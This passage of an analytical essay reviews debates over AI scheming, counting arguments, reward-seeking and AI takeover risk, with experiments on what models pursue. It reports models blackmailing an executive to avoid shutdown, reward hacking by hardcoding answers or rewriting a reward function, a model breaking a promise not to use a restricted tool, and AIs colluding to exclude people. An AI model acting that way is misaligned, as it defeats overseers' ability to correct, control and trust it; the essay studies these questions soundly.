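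Byrnes's main objection was that Pope and Belrose had themselves described only one kind of machine. He expects the most powerful AI to work more like a brain and to keep learning as it works. Even reading the morning newspaper would make such a system slightly different from the one its makers had tested. He asked Pope and Belrose to say clearly that their essay wouldn't apply to it. Belrose denied that their case depended on language models. She said developers could test the effects of this learning by letting the AI learn for a while in different settings and watching what happened. That would catch changes that appear during the test, but not ones that take longer.

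Byrnes also thought an AI takeover was likely even if there were an easy way to control AI, because some people wouldn't use it. Someone determined to win a war or get rich may decide that the best way is to build an AI that is just as determined to do it. Belrose replied that their 1 percent estimate left out deliberate misuse. The estimate therefore covers only part of what Byrnes fears, even if Belrose is right about the technology. She expected good AIs to restrain bad ones, as good people have more or less restrained bad people for millennia. Another participant asked whether the Atlantic slave trade was evidence that good people hadn't done this well enough.

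### Counting possible goals

In 2023 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith published a report on "scheming", which means behaving well in training to pursue some other aim later. He observed that a model that isn't scheming needs fairly specific aims to score well, while a schemer could have almost any long-term aim, since almost any would give it a reason to score well. In that sense there are "more" possible schemers, so other things being equal we should expect training to produce one. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a post from May 2026, gives the general form of the argument, which is that if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we will probably draw an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y.

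Belrose and Pope think we do have such a reason. In AI Optimists' *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), they apply the same reasoning to a network that learned to add numbers of up to four digits. The network trained on 992 of the 100 million possible sums, each with 19,999 possible answers. The number of ways to fill in the remaining answers is about 430 million digits long, and almost all of those ways get nearly every answer wrong. By counting alone, we would expect the network to get the 992 sums right and guess at the rest, but such networks learn to add.

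Networks can memorise without generalising. Tom Goldstein and colleagues made some that did this on purpose, by rewarding a network for doing badly on new examples. These networks got almost every training example right but did no better than chance on new ones. Their weights were close to those of the network that ordinary training found, which got 98.5 percent of new examples right. Training is evidently much more likely to find some of the networks that fit the data than others.

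Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that every possibility should get the same probability if we have no reason to favour any of them. Used carelessly, it gives any event a 50 percent chance, because the event either happens or doesn't. They conclude that the chance of scheming arising by itself is perhaps 0.1 percent or less. Carlsmith had put it at about 25 percent for advanced AI trained by ordinary methods.

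Defenders of the argument answered that nobody should count all possibilities equally. One reply in the discussion below the essay, apparently by Byrnes, treats counting and simplicity as two ways of describing the same thing. If you choose a rule by tossing a coin to write a long string of zeros and ones, a rule that takes 10 digits to specify turns up about once in 1,024 tries, because the other digits can be anything. A rule that takes 20 digits turns up about once in a million. Addition is far simpler than a list of millions of random answers, so this way of counting implies that the network will learn to add.

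In the same reply, the commenter argues that a system able to scheme could have any aim and still give the right answers in training, because doing so would be the best way to pursue that aim. If so, right answers are weak evidence of such a system's aim. But the commenter concedes that counting arguments are negligible evidence of doom if we have other reasons to rule out scheming.

Another commenter took more comfort from an experiment with a video game. Researchers had rewarded a program for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right whether or not the coin was there. When they moved the coin in a couple of percent of the training rounds, the program learned to go for the coin. It learned none of the countless bizarre rules that would also have fitted those rounds. But the researchers first had to notice that the coin's position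 was the problem.

Belrose and Pope are right that the number of possible bad aims doesn't show that bad aims are likely. But refuting that argument doesn't show that the chance is 0.1 percent, which would take separate reasons to think bad aims are unlikely. They do offer a few. One is that networks favour rules whose output changes little when the input changes a little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically in response to a subtle cue. This can be investigated, but it seems weak support for such a small number.

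They also doubt that a network has a "goal slot", a part that holds its goal while the rest works out how to achieve it. They think "goal" is mostly people's shorthand for a pattern of behaviour. They imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes plans for operations and a second program picks the plan least likely to lead to a lawsuit. Given enough proposals, the system would find plans that fool the second program, such as having staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate. It wouldn't start blackmailing the hospital's managers to get operations cancelled. This is a good reason to doubt that a part labelled "objective" will make a system scheme. But the example still supports Aims, because the makers didn't intend a hospital that never operates.

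### What a reward does

Turner was an ally of Belrose and Pope, although his theorems about power-seeking had provided some of the best mathematical support for worries about AI risk. In 2022 he argued that reward is not the "optimization target" of a trained system, meaning that a system trained with rewards won't mainly aim to get rewards. He credited conversations with Pope for the idea.

Reinforcement learning makes a network more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward, but the network need not represent reward at all. Suppose a robot gets a reward whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens whatever led it to notice the rubbish, pick it up and carry it. If the robot later finds a button that gives it rewards, its training will not have taught it to press buttons. Pressing this one might even weaken its goal of collecting rubbish, which would give it a reason not to press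 the button.

Turner used evolution as a counterexample to the view that such systems seek reward by definition. Evolution selected for reproductive success without producing animals that care about it above all, so selection for reward needn't produce machines that care above all about reward. This use of evolution is more modest than Yudkowsky's, because a single counterexample refutes a claim about what must always happen. Pope had made a similar point about prediction. He wrote that water runs downhill but doesn't dig lakebeds deeper so that it can sink further, and that a language model likewise predicts text without wanting to.

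If Turner is right, a robot won't take over the world to protect its reward button. But then its makers can't infer its aims from the reward they chose, and it may pursue something other than what they rewarded, which is what Aims describes. Turner is fairly optimistic because he thinks developers can use rewards to build good motives. His argument rules out one bad aim, but it doesn't show how often developers will succeed in building good ones.

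One reply is that training can produce a network that works out how to earn rewards. *When is reward ever the optimization target* describes a system that learns to change its choice after five failures. This may look like a habit, but the system could also be calculating how likely it is that the rules have changed and which choice would now earn the most reward. In that case, the network is pursuing reward, even though the training method contains no such calculation.

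Turner has since withdrawn one of his arguments. He had thought that a system early in its training wouldn't know about rewards, so it was very unlikely to start seeking them. But before reinforcement learning begins, a language model has already been trained on text about rewards and on many stories in which clever machines pursue them. He now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously.

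He also distinguishes it from what people call reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well, for example by writing the expected answers into a program instead of solving the problem. He agrees that models do this often, but argues that they don't care about the reward itself. He cites an Anthropic experiment that gradually nudged Claude towards rewriting its own reward function. By his count, Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials.

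### Hotz and Yudkowsky

In August 2023 Yudkowsky debated George Hotz, a programmer who became famous as a teenager for unlocking the iPhone. Hotz wrote the next day that he thought the crux was whether AIs would look more like formal systems, which people can prove things about, or like "inscrutable weight matrices" (the tables of numbers inside a network). He expected them to look like weight matrices, more or less forever, and thought this was good.

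His reason concerned the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Yudkowsky thought superintelligent AIs could find a way to cooperate even if they played only once. Researchers at his institute had shown that certain simple programs can do this by reading each other's code and proving how the other will act. Hotz was 99 percent sure this was impossible for complex systems in the real world, and said he would never show his source code to someone he was negotiating with.

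Whether AIs can make firm agreements with each other matters because many people, including Belrose, hope that rival AIs will keep one another in check. If AIs can make such agreements, they might agree to share the world and leave people out. Hotz makes a good case that opaque networks couldn't prove their intentions to each other. But people cooperate without proofs, relying on reputation, contracts and long acquaintance, and capable AIs might do the same. The opacity that Hotz welcomes also makes it harder for a network's makers to tell what it will do, which is the difficulty behind Control.

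Hotz also expected slow and predictable progress. He estimated that all the world's computers could do 2 zettaflops (2 × 10²¹ calculations a second), against 160,000 for all human brains. The machines would need about 16 doublings to catch up, which would take 64 years at his assumed rate of one doubling every four years. The estimate depends heavily on that rate, and doubling every year would cut it to 16 years. It also compares machines with all of humanity, whereas Capability requires only a system that plans better than the people trying to control it.

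### Grown and not designed

Yudkowsky and Soares restated their case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). They accept much of what their critics say about how engineers make these systems. They write that companies grow an AI more than they design it, so engineers understand the process but not the thing it produces. They argue that training for success on hard tasks favours systems that pursue goals doggedly but doesn't determine which goals. According to the book's website, there are "many ways to perform well in training".

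So the book doesn't rely on a program with a fixed goal that somebody wrote down. Pope and Belrose see a mass of learned habits with no single goal that could turn dangerous, but Yudkowsky and Soares see no way to know what those habits will add up to in a much more capable system. The book still relies on an analogy with evolution. One example is sucralose, a calorie-free sweetener invented by a species that evolved to like sugar for its energy. Pope's objection to the ice cream story also applies to the sucralose example.

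Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the book relies on "vague theoretical arguments, illustrated through lengthy parables and analogies" instead of evidence. They have an interest in the matter, since they write that critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world, but the complaint is fair. If an AI's good behaviour now doesn't count against the theory, as Soares said of the squirrels, it is hard to see what evidence could count against it before it was too late.

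### Tests of what models pursue

Researchers have since tried to find out what goals models pursue. In June 2025 a team at Anthropic had models handle email at an invented company. The emails revealed that an executive was about to shut the model down and replace it, and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to expose him in 96 percent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did in 80 percent.

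This closely resembles Russell's coffee robot, but the researchers had put the compromising facts in plain view and left the model few other options. They also said they knew of no such behaviour in real use. In another version of the experiment, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55 percent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it wrote that it was a test. So the model wasn't simply acting out a scene it took to be fictional, though what a model writes about its beliefs is uncertain evidence of them.

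Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, several of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, compared such research to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers had relied on striking anecdotes and read human intentions into the apes' behavior. Summerfield and colleagues thought studies of scheming made similar mistakes, and asked for proper control conditions and clearer hypotheses.

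A July 2026 experiment by researchers from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research meets some of these demands. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examined whether OpenAI's o3 did what it believed its grader (the program or model that scores its answers) would reward. The researchers studied versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved at different points during reinforcement learning, before any safety training.

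The researchers made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented articles, papers and textbooks. In the first copy's texts, graders reward one style of programming and OpenAI's leadership prefers another. In the second copy's texts, the preferences are reversed. If the first copy used the first style in 80 percent of its programs and the second copy used it in 30 percent, the "grader gap" would be 50 percentage points. A model unaffected by either group's preferences would show no gap. Neither would a model that was affected only by how often the style appeared in its training texts, because both copies were trained on texts about it.

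The gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on. When the researchers set other authorities against each other, such as the user and OpenAI's leadership, the gap stayed small. They then tested honesty instead of programming style. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then couldn't finish the task without it. The model's belief about what the grader rewarded had a much larger effect on whether it kept its promise in the late version than in the early one.

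The researchers checked the measure on models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat for rewards. One model had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 without that training. The gap changed much less in a second model, which had not learned to cheat as much.

This is better evidence for Aims than the blackmail experiment, because the researchers compared matched copies and nobody set out to make o3 care about its grader. But it covers only one training run, the public never used these versions of the model, and a preference for one programming style harms nobody. The researchers also say their definition doesn't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other aim.

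Højmark and colleagues also cite two of Anthropic's recent assessments of its own models. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the network's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes. Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 increasingly keeps track of whether it could exploit its surroundings for reward, and that this can affect its behavior. A model can be aware of a grader without being motivated to please it, just as a student can know about an exam and still care about the subject.

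According to *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a common reaction to o3's reasoning was that the model was "just" seeking reward, so the results were less worrying. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* partly supports this view. A schemer must also reason that scoring well now will serve its long-term aim, and training might let that extra step fade because it never affects the score. Pope and Belrose had made a similar case about secret plans. But in Redwood's account, the remaining system might want high scores, or want developers to keep using it, and neither is what the developers intended.

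### What would count as evidence

People on both sides now want to settle more of the dispute by experiment. Carlsmith welcomed Belrose and Pope's attack and said he considered experiments the most promising source of evidence about scheming. Belrose and Pope want to turn questions about an AI's goals into questions about its observable behaviour.

Redwood Research describes an "honest test", in which developers truthfully offer an AI control over its own training inside a sealed-off system and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A model that cared only about its current reward should accept, provided it believed the offer. Turner has published conditions under which he would admit his prediction had failed. Across many kinds of task, a model would have to choose reward without finishing the task over finishing it without reward more than 70 percent of the time. The tendency would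 have to come from ordinary training, and the model would have to try to influence the reward signal itself.

The o3 results partly meet these conditions. When a user asked one late version for a random odd number, it noticed a stray block of text about a grader that rewarded even numbers, and answered "4". The tendency also seems to have come from ordinary training. But a single answer is far from 70 percent across many tasks, and Højmark and colleagues didn't test whether the model would interfere with the reward signal.

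Soares would still say that good behaviour in today's models is not substantial evidence of safety, and he can consistently treat bad behaviour as a serious warning. Suppose someone gives his theory a 50 percent chance, and thinks a test would catch a model misbehaving 10 percent of the time if the theory is right and 1 percent of the time if it is wrong. Misbehaviour would then raise the estimate to 91 percent, while good behaviour would lower it only to 48 percent. This difference depends on the test being poor at exposing bad aims. If it would instead catch misbehaviour 80 percent of the time when the theory is right, good behaviour would lower the estimate to 17 percent.
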